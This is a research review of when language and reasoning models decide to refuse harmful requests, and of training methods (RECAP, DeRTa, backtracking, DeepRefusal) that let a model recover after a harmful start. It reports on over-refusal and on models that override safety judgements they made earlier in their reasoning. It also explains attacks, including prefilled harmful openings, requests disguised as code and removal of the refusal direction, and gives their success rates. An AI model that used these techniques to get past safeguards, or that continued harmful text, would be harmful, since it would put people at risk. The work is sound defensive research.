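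Both this study and the one by Yin and colleagues include the distilled Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement, but the choice of comparison may. At that position, a non-reasoning model is about to write the first word of a refusal, while a reasoning model is about to start reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that the distilled models nearly always opened with a word such as "Okay", even when they went on to refuse. Part of the drop may therefore come from the format.

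The start of the reasoning strongly influences what follows. When the researchers replaced the first token with a word about safety, harmful responses fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the distilled Qwen. Phrases of up to eight tokens were not reliably better. However, the safety word might well have helped even if the refusal signal had never dropped.

Yang and colleagues then trained an artificial token for the same position, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It reduced harmful responses to 2.2% and 4.8%. With a similarly trained token placed before the user's prompt, the rates were 41.9% and 64.9%, higher than with no token, by almost 16 percentage points in Qwen. The first token also raised the over-refusal score on XSTest, where lower is better, from 5.2 to 11.6 in Llama and from 13.2 to 37.2 in Qwen.

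### Strengthening the first safety judgement

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeKey*, focus on a slightly later point. They read 30 responses from the distilled Llama-8B and 30 from a version fine-tuned for safety. Every response began by restating the user's request, and the next sentence usually showed whether the model would treat the request as a danger or as a task. The researchers call this the key sentence, and they found one in 86.7% of the original model's responses and in all of the fine-tuned model's. Knowing how each response ended may have influenced their reading. In some cases, the original model raised a safety concern early but answered anyway.

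The restatement often contained enough information to identify the harm. Zhou and colleagues collected 148 restatements from successful attacks on the fine-tuned model and prompted the same model to classify each one without the original request. It classified 80.4% of them as unsafe. The test included no harmless restatements, so a model that classified everything as unsafe would have scored 100%.

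SafeKey adds two objectives to ordinary fine-tuning, both in the last 40% of training. The first trains the model so that two small classifiers can more easily predict from its activations whether the request is harmful. One classifier uses the request and the restatement, and the other uses the restatement alone. The second objective trains the model to write the key sentence from its own restatement, with the request hidden.

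The classifiers accounted for most of the reduction in harmful responses. Across six safety tests, the 7B model gave responses with the most harmful grade 25.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. The rate was 18.5% with the classifiers alone, 24.8% with the hidden request alone and 17.8% with both. The correction appeared at the key sentence, where the trained model more often expressed a safety concern. The model's predictions also moved further from the original's throughout the first 50 tokens of a harmful response, so the effect extended beyond that sentence.

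*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) moves the safety decision earlier still, by training models to make it before they start reasoning. These models refused harmful requests at a high rate and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones than models trained with another method, R2D, though wrong refusals remained a noticeable problem in some settings.

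### Training a model to abandon flawed reasoning

A good first judgement doesn't help a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that four distilled models' average share of safe answers fell from 58.4% to 37.1% when they had to continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning.

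Their training method, RECAP, makes the model practise getting out of such situations. It uses reinforcement learning on harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and mathematics problems. For half of the safety requests, the model continues from up to 500 words of bad reasoning by another model. This reasoning leans towards compliance when the request is harmful and towards refusal when it is harmless. The reward depends only on the final answer, and training updates the model only on the tokens it writes itself. This meets the condition for learning late recovery in Young's analysis, because what the model writes after the bad reasoning still determines whether the result is harmful.

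Supplying the model with safe reasoning instead of flawed reasoning gave worse results than supplying none, probably because the model could earn the reward by following it. Supplying flawed reasoning for every harmful request was also worse than supplying it for half, because the model then got no practice in starting its own reasoning well.

Peng and colleagues recorded where the trained model first questioned its reasoning after a harmful start. This happened in the first quarter of the model's own reasoning in 31.1% of cases, in the second quarter in 32.1%, in the third in 24.8% and in the last in 12.0%. This is the best evidence so far that training can spread correction through the reasoning. But the positions are relative to the length of the trace, and a model may stop reasoning soon after it decides to refuse, so an early change can be counted as a late one. For example, if the model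 reconsiders at token 100 and finishes at token 120, the change falls in the last quarter.

SafeKey and RECAP had different effects on harmless requests. Both studies trained the distilled Llama-8B:

| Training | Harmful responses to StrongREJECT | XSTest score, higher means fewer wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: original model | 26.5% | 96.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.6% | 82.6 |
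| SafeKey | 0.0% | 78.2 |
| Peng and colleagues: original model | 42.2% | 90.4 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 78.0 |
| RECAP | 0.3% | 91.9 |

The scores are comparable only within each study. Even the original model's results differ between studies, partly because Zhou and colleagues judged the whole response and counted only the most harmful grade, while Peng and colleagues judged the final answer. SafeKey added to the over-refusal that ordinary fine-tuning had caused, while RECAP removed it, probably in part because its training gives the model practice in abandoning needless refusals. In the larger distilled Qwen-14B, however, ordinary reinforcement learning hadn't increased over-refusal on XSTest, and RECAP's score was the same.

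### More chances to refuse, or one decision in a new place?

Several results suggest that the start of the answer still has a special role. In one test, Peng and colleagues supplied the entire chain of thought, so the model had to go straight to its answer. The RECAP-trained Llama still answered safely in 98.1% of cases, compared with 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Neither model could reconsider in reasoning of its own, so the refusals must have come at or after the point where the answer began.

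*What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small study of unsafe medical requests, translated a model's internal signals into words. Safety concerns appeared while the model read both requests it refused and requests it answered. Refusal language was concentrated at the start of the answer, and it appeared in the output signals for all 14 refused requests but none of the six answered ones. Reasoning seems to change the form of refusals very little. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* compared four pairs of models with and without reasoning and found that the frequency of features such as apologies differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points.

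If a model decided whether to refuse only at the start of its answer, correcting its reasoning would not correct the outcome so often. But reasoning can also make a response less safe. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes models that identify a risk early in their reasoning and later override that judgement. Longer reasoning gives such a model more opportunities to reverse its decision in either direction.

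The evidence therefore suggests that models decide whether to refuse at different points, depending on their training. Weakly aligned distilled models often decide in their first sentence. GPT-OSS-20B decides more gradually, and RECAP produces corrections throughout the reasoning trace. In each case, the model can still depart from its reasoning when it begins the answer.

A direct test would cut the reasoning after every sentence and, in separate runs from each cut, let the model finish reasoning or make it answer immediately. If the model decides whether to refuse while reasoning, the refusal rate among the immediate answers should shift at particular sentences. That rate should be about the same at every cut if the model decides only when it starts its answer. Yin and colleagues did something close to the immediate-answer part of this test and found that refusals increased with less reasoning,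 which is evidence against the model deciding only at the start of the answer.

### Is a safe answer after harmful reasoning a correction?

Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, judged the reasoning and the answer separately in the distilled Qwen-7B's responses to StrongREJECT's harmful requests. Both were unsafe in 52.1% of responses. In another 25.2%, the reasoning was unsafe but the answer was safe, so an evaluation of answers alone would miss the unsafe reasoning. The reverse occurred in only 1.3%. About a third of the responses with unsafe reasoning therefore ended in a safe answer, and more than half of the safe answers followed unsafe reasoning.

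These figures are less certain than those for answers alone. On a set of 100 responses, GPT-4o, the judge in this study, matched human labels for 90% of answers but only 85% of reasoning. Another judge matched them for 87% of answers but only 63% of reasoning. Reasoning is harder to classify because a model may have to describe a danger to recognise it.

The pattern extends to larger and more recent models, though the average difference is small. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, gave 15 models about 41,000 prompts each and scored the reasoning and the answer in every response from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles. On average, the reasoning was more harmful than the answer in every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest gap, in the Gemini model, was only 0.028 points, because most responses raised little concern. Companies tend not to release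 the unaltered reasoning of their models, so the scores for those models may not cover everything they wrote.

Whether such a response counts as recovery depends on who can read the reasoning. If the user sees only the answer, the refusal comes in time. If the reasoning is visible, or software passes it to another program, the refusal comes too late to keep the harmful material from being disclosed.

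It also matters where the change occurred. In one example from Li and colleagues, the model considered harmful details and then decided to refuse while still reasoning, so it corrected itself before answering. In other cases the reasoning may stay harmful to the end and the answer may not follow from it. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B produced unsafe reasoning and then refused. A version of the model altered to remove its refusals wrote unsafe material in both the reasoning and the answer. Labels for the reasoning and the answer alone can't distinguish a correction made during reasoning from a refusal the model would have given regardless of its reasoning.

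The distinction affects how developers should train these models. RECAP's reward doesn't penalize harmful reasoning as long as the answer is safe. Yun and colleagues instead score the reasoning and the answer separately, and add a joint score equal to the lower of the two. With the joint score alone, a model whose reasoning was as harmful as possible would get no credit for then giving a safer answer. The separate answer score gives it that credit.

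## What happens when part of the response was written by someone else?

Several experiments described so far began a model's response with a prefill, text that the model had not written. This lets researchers place a model in the middle of a harmful answer and see whether it stops. However, a model may behave differently after a harmful opening that it wrote itself.

### Why a model continues text it did not write

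Prefill has ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for software developers, recommends it for skipping preambles, getting output in a fixed format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. A developer who wants a list in a particular data format can supply the opening bracket, and the model will usually complete the list.

This works because a language model has no record of who wrote each token. Software puts the supplied tokens after the assistant header, where the model's own tokens would go, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. If someone pastes in exactly what the model would have written, the model's activations are the same as if it had written the text itself, apart from small rounding differences. A model can therefore infer that it didn't write a passage only from the content.

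Prefill also reduces the number of responses needed to test recovery. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer once in every 1,000 responses. Without prefill, a researcher would have to generate about 100,000 responses to see what the model does next in 100 such cases. With prefill, the researcher needs only 100 and can choose how far into the harmful answer the model takes over.

### How refusal falls with depth

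Zhang and colleagues used this approach with AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The open models they compared, including OpenAI's gpt-oss (released in 2025), refused about 100% of the requests with no supplied text, but fewer than 10% after 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, kept refusing for longer, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests on four test sets.

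These rates look worse than those that Qi and colleagues found for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which often stayed safe after 40 supplied tokens. However, the two studies used different models and different measures. Qi and colleagues judged whether the output was harmful, while Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases, so a vague and useless answer would usually count as safe in the first study but not in the second.

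The supplied answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, so the first 25 tokens were less than 1% of a typical answer and may have contained little more than a promise to help. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues give for Claude Sonnet 4, the first 100 to 200 tokens were generic, but the model then wrote harmful text, sometimes more than 4,000 tokens. The drop in refusals at 25 tokens therefore mainly shows that models rarely back out once an answer has started helpfully. The near-zero refusal rates at 500 tokens are better evidence that models don't resume refusing when the text becomes explicitly harmful.

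As in Gemma-2-9B, a new assistant header brought refusals back. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95%, even after 500 supplied tokens.

### Does a refusal at the start protect the rest?

Lyu and colleagues tested whether an opening refusal keeps the rest of a response safe, as it should if a model tends to continue as it began. They cut off a refusal at a random point, added a short passage from a harmful answer and let the model continue. Two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, produced harmful output in more than 75% of cases. Longer passages generally had a stronger effect, but even ten tokens could redirect the response.

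The researchers also compared a harmful passage inside a refusal with one at the very start. For this, they used a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat they had trained further on ordinary refusals and harmless instructions.

| Share of harmful responses | 25 harmful tokens | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage inside a refusal | 76.6% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| Passage at the start | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |

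The two rows differ by at most two percentage points, about as much as the results varied between training runs. The refusal before the passage gave no measurable protection, so the latest text evidently had more influence than the opening. The table averages over the random cuts, so it might still hide a difference between short and long refusals.

Such a response is also unnatural, since it changes direction abruptly. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) saw a similar reversal in text that a model had written itself. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small programming model, on harmful cybersecurity examples. They then gave it 110 harmful requests and grouped them by how likely the model was to open with a refusal.

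| Initial probability of refusal | Requests | Refused at first, then turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

The difference between the last two groups is within sampling error. Even when the model was almost certain to open with a refusal, most of its responses turned harmful.

A refusal at the start still lowers the risk of a harmful response but doesn't remove it. In a separate test on 30 requests, Tian and colleagues changed the model's activations to make a refusing opening less likely, and the share of harmful responses rose from about 10% to 63%.

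It is unclear why the openings survived the fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. Tian and colleagues also report, elsewhere in their study, that refusing openings became much less likely, so the pattern may depend on the training data. The reversals came from a model deliberately trained on harmful material, so they don't show how often an ordinary chat model would reverse course.

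### What competes inside the model?

When a harmful request is followed by the opening of a compliant answer, the request makes a model more likely to refuse, and the opening makes it more likely to continue. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for these opposing influences in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared runs in which the models refused with runs in which the models continued a compliant opening, then identified the attention heads that contributed most to the difference.

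A small group of heads in the middle and later layers had the largest effect. Switching off some of them, which the researchers called safety heads, made harmful responses more common, while switching off others, which they called continuation heads, made harmful responses less common.

The experiment shows that parts of the network push the outcome in opposite directions. The label "continuation" is less certain, because removing a head that carried information about the harmful topic would have the same effect. Deng and colleagues also examined only the first 32 tokens the models wrote, so the balance between these heads may differ later in a response.

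### When the format leaves no place for a refusal

A person can also restrict a response without writing any of it, as in the experiment by Epifantsev and colleagues that limited answers to a single letter. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused in this format, even on questions that it usually refused in open-ended form. It also chose the right letter about as often on those questions as on ones it had never refused. Its refusals therefore depended on the format rather than on a lack of knowledge.

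The instruction to answer with a letter had this effect whether it came from the user or from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

To test whether choosing a letter competes with refusing, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads that most strongly promoted the answer letters. On questions that Llama usually refused, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65. The probability of "I", the usual start of a refusal, rose from less than 1% to about 5%. Switching off ten randomly chosen heads in the same layers made little difference.

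This is good evidence of competition, but 5% is far below the model's refusal rate on the same questions in open-ended form. The ten heads therefore explain only a small part of the effect, and even less of it in Qwen3-8B.

The study examined only the next token, so a model that gave a letter and then objected would count as having answered. The results show that the format prevents a refusal at the first token, but not whether the model would refuse if it could keep writing.

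### Can a model tell that it did not write the text?

Supplied text would be a poor test of recovery if models recognised it and reacted to its origin. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of this in how confidently models continue different texts. They measured the entropy of the next-token distribution,

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

which is zero when the model is certain of the next token v and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat responses and 1.74 on ordinary web text. The higher figure is equivalent to an even choice among about six tokens.

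Chat responses and web text differ in many ways, so a fairer comparison uses the same questions and format. The researchers had five chat models answer 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy on all five sets of answers. Each model was most certain on its own answers. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Many refusal experiments use models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may react more strongly to supplied text than those experiments suggest.

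Llama-3.1-70B could also report a prefill when asked. In one test, the prompt left the topic open and the researchers supplied the start of an answer on a particular topic. They then replaced the model's stored activations for the prompt with those from a prompt that asked for that topic. In four of five subject areas, the probability that the model would report a prefill fell below 1%. The reverse change could make the model report a prefill when it had written the answer itself.

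The model therefore seems to compare a response with a plan it formed while reading the prompt. If it also does this with harmful requests, a plan to refuse could remain in the activations for the prompt while the model continues an answer that someone else wrote. G. and Lindsey did not test this.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied newer commercial models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used either/or questions about harmless preferences, such as small independent games or blockbusters, because a model might reject harmful text without realising that someone else had written it. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings, then supplied text that favoured the other option.

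When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had inserted part of its response, it identified the supplied text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared. It never disowned an unaltered response. But recognising the text and resisting it were often separate:

| Where the text appeared | Recognised it but followed it | Did not recognise it but changed course |
|---|---|---|
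| In a passage marked as reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| In an earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Recognition and resistance depend on different features of the supplied text. When another model reworded the supplied reasoning, Anthropic's models recognised much more often that it wasn't their own, but they were not consistently more likely to resist it. In all eight models tested, resistance depended strongly on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. A model can therefore return to its usual answer without working out who wrote the text, and it could refuse after supplied harmful text in the same way.

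How often models notice text they didn't write depends heavily on how researchers ask. With the most helpful prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 95% of the supplied reasoning passages. But when Wang and colleagues simply asked 14 models to continue altered conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever commented on the change, and they rarely did.

Models can also rely on misleading clues. On a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work, along with other models' work. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added.

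This matters for safety evaluations, in which developers often write the start of a harmful course of action and check whether the model continues it. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 about such transcripts, it said in 88% of cases that it had not written the earlier messages. A model that stops because it thinks someone else wrote the messages might still continue harmful actions it had started itself. However, the researchers had no control for the 88% figure because they could not easily obtain examples of similar misconduct that the model had produced itself. The model may have denied writing the messages only because they described bad behaviour.

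### Which providers still accept supplied text?

Some providers no longer let users write the start of the model's response, known as a prefill. Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefill, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from Agno, which makes software for building AI agents. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests with a prefill can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026.

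Agno's software handles such requests by adding a user message after the supplied text. This keeps old programs running, but the supplied text becomes an earlier turn and the model starts a new one, and refusals are most likely at the start of a turn.

Anthropic has also restricted other ways of controlling a response. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject requests that force the model to call a tool, such as a search program. Like the single-letter format, forced tool use fixes the form of the response in advance.

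A further restriction applies to editing earlier turns. When a conversation continues, a developer's software normally sends back the previous messages along with encrypted blocks of Claude's reasoning. Since November 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 fail if the developer has changed anything before one of these blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the aim is to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models without permission. Developers can still send edited messages if they choose to have the reasoning removed, so the rule doesn't generally stop people from rewriting Claude's earlier turns.

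These restrictions are far from universal. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, lists OpenAI among the providers that block prefill, but found that both open and closed models were vulnerable when used through providers that accept it. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer controls all the text it reads, so a provider's rule can't stop them from using prefill.

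Blocking prefill removes one way of attacking a model, but it doesn't make the model better at stopping once a harmful response has begun. It also makes recovery harder for outside researchers to study. They can't use the ordinary interface to repeat Zhang and colleagues' test on the newest Claude models, and the results for Claude Sonnet 4 may not apply to those models.

### Does supplied text predict what follows a model's own mistakes?

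A prefill test can overestimate recovery because it gives every request a harmful opening, including requests that the model would almost always refuse. Suppose half the requests in a test are blunt and half are disguised:

| Invented example | Chance that the model starts a harmful answer | Chance of recovery after a harmful start |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt requests | 1% | 60% |
| Disguised requests | 50% | 10% |

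If the chance of recovery doesn't depend on who wrote the opening, a prefill test finds an average recovery rate of 35%. But nearly all the model's own harmful openings come from disguised requests, so the recovery rate after its own mistakes is

(0.01 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (0.01 + 0.5) = 11%.

The model's plan for its response could bias the test in the same direction. If a model has recognised a request as harmful, its activations for the prompt may still favour refusal after someone else writes a compliant opening. A model that starts a harmful answer by itself may never have planned to refuse.

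Other evidence suggests that prefill tests can also underestimate recovery. In Kim and colleagues' workshop study, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B switched to a refusal in most of the harmful responses they wrote themselves after one kind of unfinished question. They recovered much more often than the models Zhang and colleagues tested, but the two studies used different models, requests and measures. The source of the supplied text may also matter. A safety-trained model's own harmful text may be shorter or more hesitant than the text Zhang and colleagues took from a fully compliant GPT model, and so easier to turn into a refusal.

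A low refusal rate after supplied text is therefore strong evidence that a model is vulnerable when other people can write part of its response. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model would correct itself in an ordinary chat.

Researchers could measure the difference by collecting harmful answers a model wrote itself, cutting them off at different points and returning them to the model with the original prompts. This would recreate the model's situation after its own mistake, because identical tokens produce the same activations. For a reasoning model, the supplied text would have to include the reasoning. The researchers could then replace each opening with one of similar length and harmful content from another model. Any difference in refusal would come from the way the text was written. The main difficulty is collecting enough of these answers, because the safest models write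 the fewest.

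## Can training make a model correct itself at any token?

Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice in stopping once it has begun a harmful response. Several research groups have added this practice, and their models refuse much more often after a harmful start. The simplest methods put one switch to refusal in each training example, while the most fine-grained train the model to refuse at every token of a harmful response.

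### Recovery examples

In 2024 Qi and colleagues tried a direct remedy on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They cut the harmful answer after k tokens and put the refusal straight after the cut. The loss for these examples was

loss = − log P( refusal | instruction, first k tokens of the harmful answer ).

The harmful tokens served only as context and didn't count towards the loss, so the model didn't learn to write them. In half of the training examples, the number of harmful tokens, k, was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the rest, k was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers also trained the model on harmless instructions paired with its own earlier answers, so that it would keep its usual behaviour.

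Training reduced the model's share of harmful output from 42.1% to 2.8% when it had to continue from five tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it had to continue from 40 tokens. Training helped less against an attack that adds computer-optimised text to the request. The attack's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

The supplied openings in the tests were at most 40 tokens long, well within the 100 that training covered, so the tests don't show whether the model would recover at token 300. But the random cuts have the advantage that most fall mid-sentence, so the training data includes responses that break off their own sentences. The abrupt-refusal tuning by Kim and colleagues, which mostly failed to carry over to new wordings, seems to have lacked such examples.

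### Does recovery carry over to other positions?

Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same 256 instructions. The first version learned from ordinary refusals. The second learned to refuse after a harmful opening that was always 50 tokens long. For the third, the researchers cut off a refusal partway through, added 50 harmful tokens and trained the model to refuse again.

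They chose the position of the cut to make the task hard. For each example they tried 32 random positions and scored each one:

score = average log-probability of the harmful continuation − average log-probability of the model's preferred refusal,

where the refusal came from a list of four standard openings. They then trained on the position with the highest score, where the model was most inclined to continue the harmful text.

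| Successful attacks after training on | 25 harmful tokens inside a refusal | 100 inside a refusal | 25 at the start | 100 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Harmful passages at varied positions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training a model to recover from harmful openings only partly helped it recover from harmful passages elsewhere in a response. With 25 harmful tokens, the attack succeeded almost five times as often inside a refusal as at the start. Training at varied positions removed most of this weakness, but attacks with short openings succeeded slightly more often, at 6.5% against 3.8%. That difference is not much larger than the variation between training runs, and it disappears with 100-token openings. Results differed between the two other models that Lyu and colleagues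 tested. With 100-token openings, attacks on Gemma-2-9B succeeded more often after training at varied positions than after training on openings (29.2% against 22.6%), but attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded less often (23.1% against 29.0%).

After 100 harmful tokens (the bottom row of the table), the model given varied-position training failed 5.9% of the time if the response had opened with a refusal and 21.2% of the time if it had not. An opening refusal made almost no difference for the model that learned from ordinary refusals. In the varied-position training, the harmful passage always followed at least one token of a refusal, so the model may have learned to return to a refusal it had already started, which is easier than recognising harm from the passage itself. If so, the 5.9% figure understates how often the model would fail in a harmful answer of its own, which would normally contain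 no refusal to return to.

In the last version of the experiment, Lyu and colleagues both varied the training positions and selected the hardest ones. They did not test random positions without the selection step, so the benefit could come from either change.

### Training a refusal at every token

Each of these examples contains a single switch to refusal. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, trained the switch at every token of a harmful response. Their method, DeRTa, uses the loss

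loss = − log P( refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer ) − Σ log P( "sorry" | request, first t − 1 tokens of the harmful answer ).

The first term is a recovery example, with k drawn at random from the whole length of the harmful answer. The second term sums over every position t. A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore trains the model to switch at 200 positions, compared with one in a recovery example.

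The model learns to predict "sorry" whatever the answer contains at that point, whether it has produced only a few words, which may be harmless, or the most dangerous detail. In terms of the timing hypotheses, this trains a uniform tendency to refuse whenever the request is harmful, rather than an ability to find the moment when the text becomes harmful.

Yuan and colleagues trained several models on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary examples, then had people judge the responses to six kinds of attack. The table gives results for Llama-3-70B. The averages in the two middle rows are calculated from the results for each attack.

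| Successful attacks on Llama-3-70B | Request disguised as code | Chat formatting removed | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 86.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| One switch per example | 88.0% | 25.0% | 47.3% |
| A switch at every token | 28.0% | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| Both | 21.5% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Recovery examples with one switch worked well when the researchers removed the chat formatting, but not at all when they disguised the request as code. The disguised request becomes clear only as the model completes the code, so the model has too little information at the start to decide whether to refuse. Training at every token stopped most of these attacks. Exposure to harmful answers can't be the whole explanation, because DPO on the same data left the code attack's success rate at 87.5%. But the every-token loss also gives the model far more practice at refusing than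 one switch does, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more practice from the effect of spreading it across positions.

Refusals came later in the response after DeRTa training. In the standard chat versions of Llama-3, only two of the 8B model's 480 refusals and two of the 70B model's 443 came after the fifth token. With the study's ordinary safety training, about 20% of the refusals in safe responses came after the start, compared with 50% to 55% with DeRTa and its two parts. After every-token training, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal beyond the 30th token.

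Later refusals could mean that users saw more harmful text first. Yuan and colleagues checked this by counting a response as unsafe if it contained even one harmful step, whether or not the model then apologised. The average attack success rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%. Most of the late refusals must therefore have followed harmless text, such as a polite opening or ordinary code. This is good for users, but it means the study mainly shows models deciding late to refuse, and contains few cases of recovery after harmful text.

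### How much does a recovery penalty change the odds?

DeRTa's loss sets no limit on how likely "sorry" should become. Young proposes a penalty that does, as a way around the result that ordinary training has no effect once the harm score is settled. The new objective adds a term for each token of a set of harmful openings:

penalty = μ × Σ γ^(t−1) × (1 − P( recovery token at t )).

A recovery token is one that could start a refusal, such as "Sorry". The number μ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, can make it weaker at later tokens. Training still penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, as measured by the KL divergence.

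Young works out the best trade-off between the penalty and this cost for tokens beyond the harm horizon. If p is the base model's probability of a recovery token, the new probability P satisfies

log( P / (1 − P) ) = log( p / (1 − p) ) + μγ^(t−1).

The penalty thus adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, regardless of the preceding text. Suppose p is 1% and μ is 3. The log-odds start at log(0.01/0.99), or −4.6, and rise to −1.6, a probability of about 17%. With a discount γ of 0.99 per token, the shift at token 100 is 3 × 0.99^99, or about 1.1, and the probability rises to only about 3%.

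| Invented example, base chance 1%, μ = 3 | Token 1 | Token 50 | Token 100 | Token 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Discount of 0.99 per token | 17% | 6% | 3% | 1.5% |

These chances are for a single token, so a model with a 3% chance of recovery at every token would recover within 50 tokens about 78% of the time. The base chance matters more than the discount. Deep in a harmful answer, the base chance may be closer to one in a million, and a shift of 3 raises that to about one in 50,000. Young calculates that a one-in-a-million chance needs a shift of about 13.8 to become an even chance.

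A stronger or deeper penalty also increases the KL divergence. In the example, the divergence is about 0.33 at token 1 and 0.013 at token 100 with the discount. Without the discount, it would stay at 0.33 for every token, so the total would grow with the length of the response. Young notes that the actual total may be lower because the KL term averages over responses that the model writes itself. A safety-trained model seldom writes harmful openings, so large changes after such openings add little to the average. This may help explain why recovery examples did so little damage to the model's ordinary answers.

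No experiment has tested the theory, and two problems could limit it in practice. One is that a model can write a recovery token without correcting itself. If "I" is on the list of recovery tokens, a model can reduce the penalty by writing "I" and then continuing the harmful answer.

The other problem is that the penalty would act slowly. Raising the raw score of a recovery token reduces 1 − P at a rate of P(1 − P), which is 0.0099 when P is 1%. DeRTa's loss uses −log P, which falls at a rate of 1 − P, or 0.99. That is a hundred times faster, and the ratio grows as recovery becomes rarer. Young's formula describes the best final result, which training with this penalty might take a very long time to reach.

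### Letting the model discard what it wrote

The methods so far leave harmful text in place and add a refusal after it. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) instead trains a model to produce a special reset token when part of its response is unsafe, and then write a new response from the beginning. The software returns only the text after the token. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model avoid the same mistake.

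Reset methods use training targets that resemble recovery examples. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), they usually leave the harmful passage out of the loss and train the model to produce the reset token and a suitable refusal, often with DPO as well.

A reset token has no grammatical role, so a model can produce it in the middle of a phrase without leaving a broken sentence in the final response. This removes one possible reason to wait for a full stop. But deleting text protects the reader only if the software holds it back instead of displaying each token immediately.

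*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* allows only one reset per response, which lets developers teach the behaviour with existing training methods. One reset seems to be enough, because responses after a reset are almost always safe. That finding covers only responses in which the model reset, so it doesn't measure how often the model missed harmful text and never reset.

Restarting a response of several pages is wasteful if only one sentence is unsafe. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore trains models to return to any point in the response and replace only the unsafe part. Developers can also turn this behaviour off for particular safety rules or change how often it happens. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* simplifies the process by having the model write one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to go back.

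This method gives the finest control of the methods, because the model chooses both where to stop and how much to remove. It is also harder for the model, which has to find where the problem starts as well as notice it. If the model goes back too few tokens, some of the harmful text remains.

### Removing the refusal signal during training

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, make refusal harder inside the network. Their method, DeepRefusal, starts by finding a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from the activations makes many chat models comply. If h is the list of activations and r is the direction, scaled to length 1, the removal is

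h′ = h − (r·h) r.

During training, Xie and colleagues choose each layer with a probability of 0.5, then choose each token within those layers with the same probability, so the removal affects about a quarter of the combinations of layer and token. The model still has to refuse, so it has to learn to rebuild the signal from what remains. They combine this with recovery examples that have harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens.

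| Successful attacks on Llama-3-8B | Harmful opening | Request disguised as code | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 86.8% | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| Further training on ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 58.8% | 83.5% |
| Recovery examples | 3.0% | 46.7% | 77.7% |
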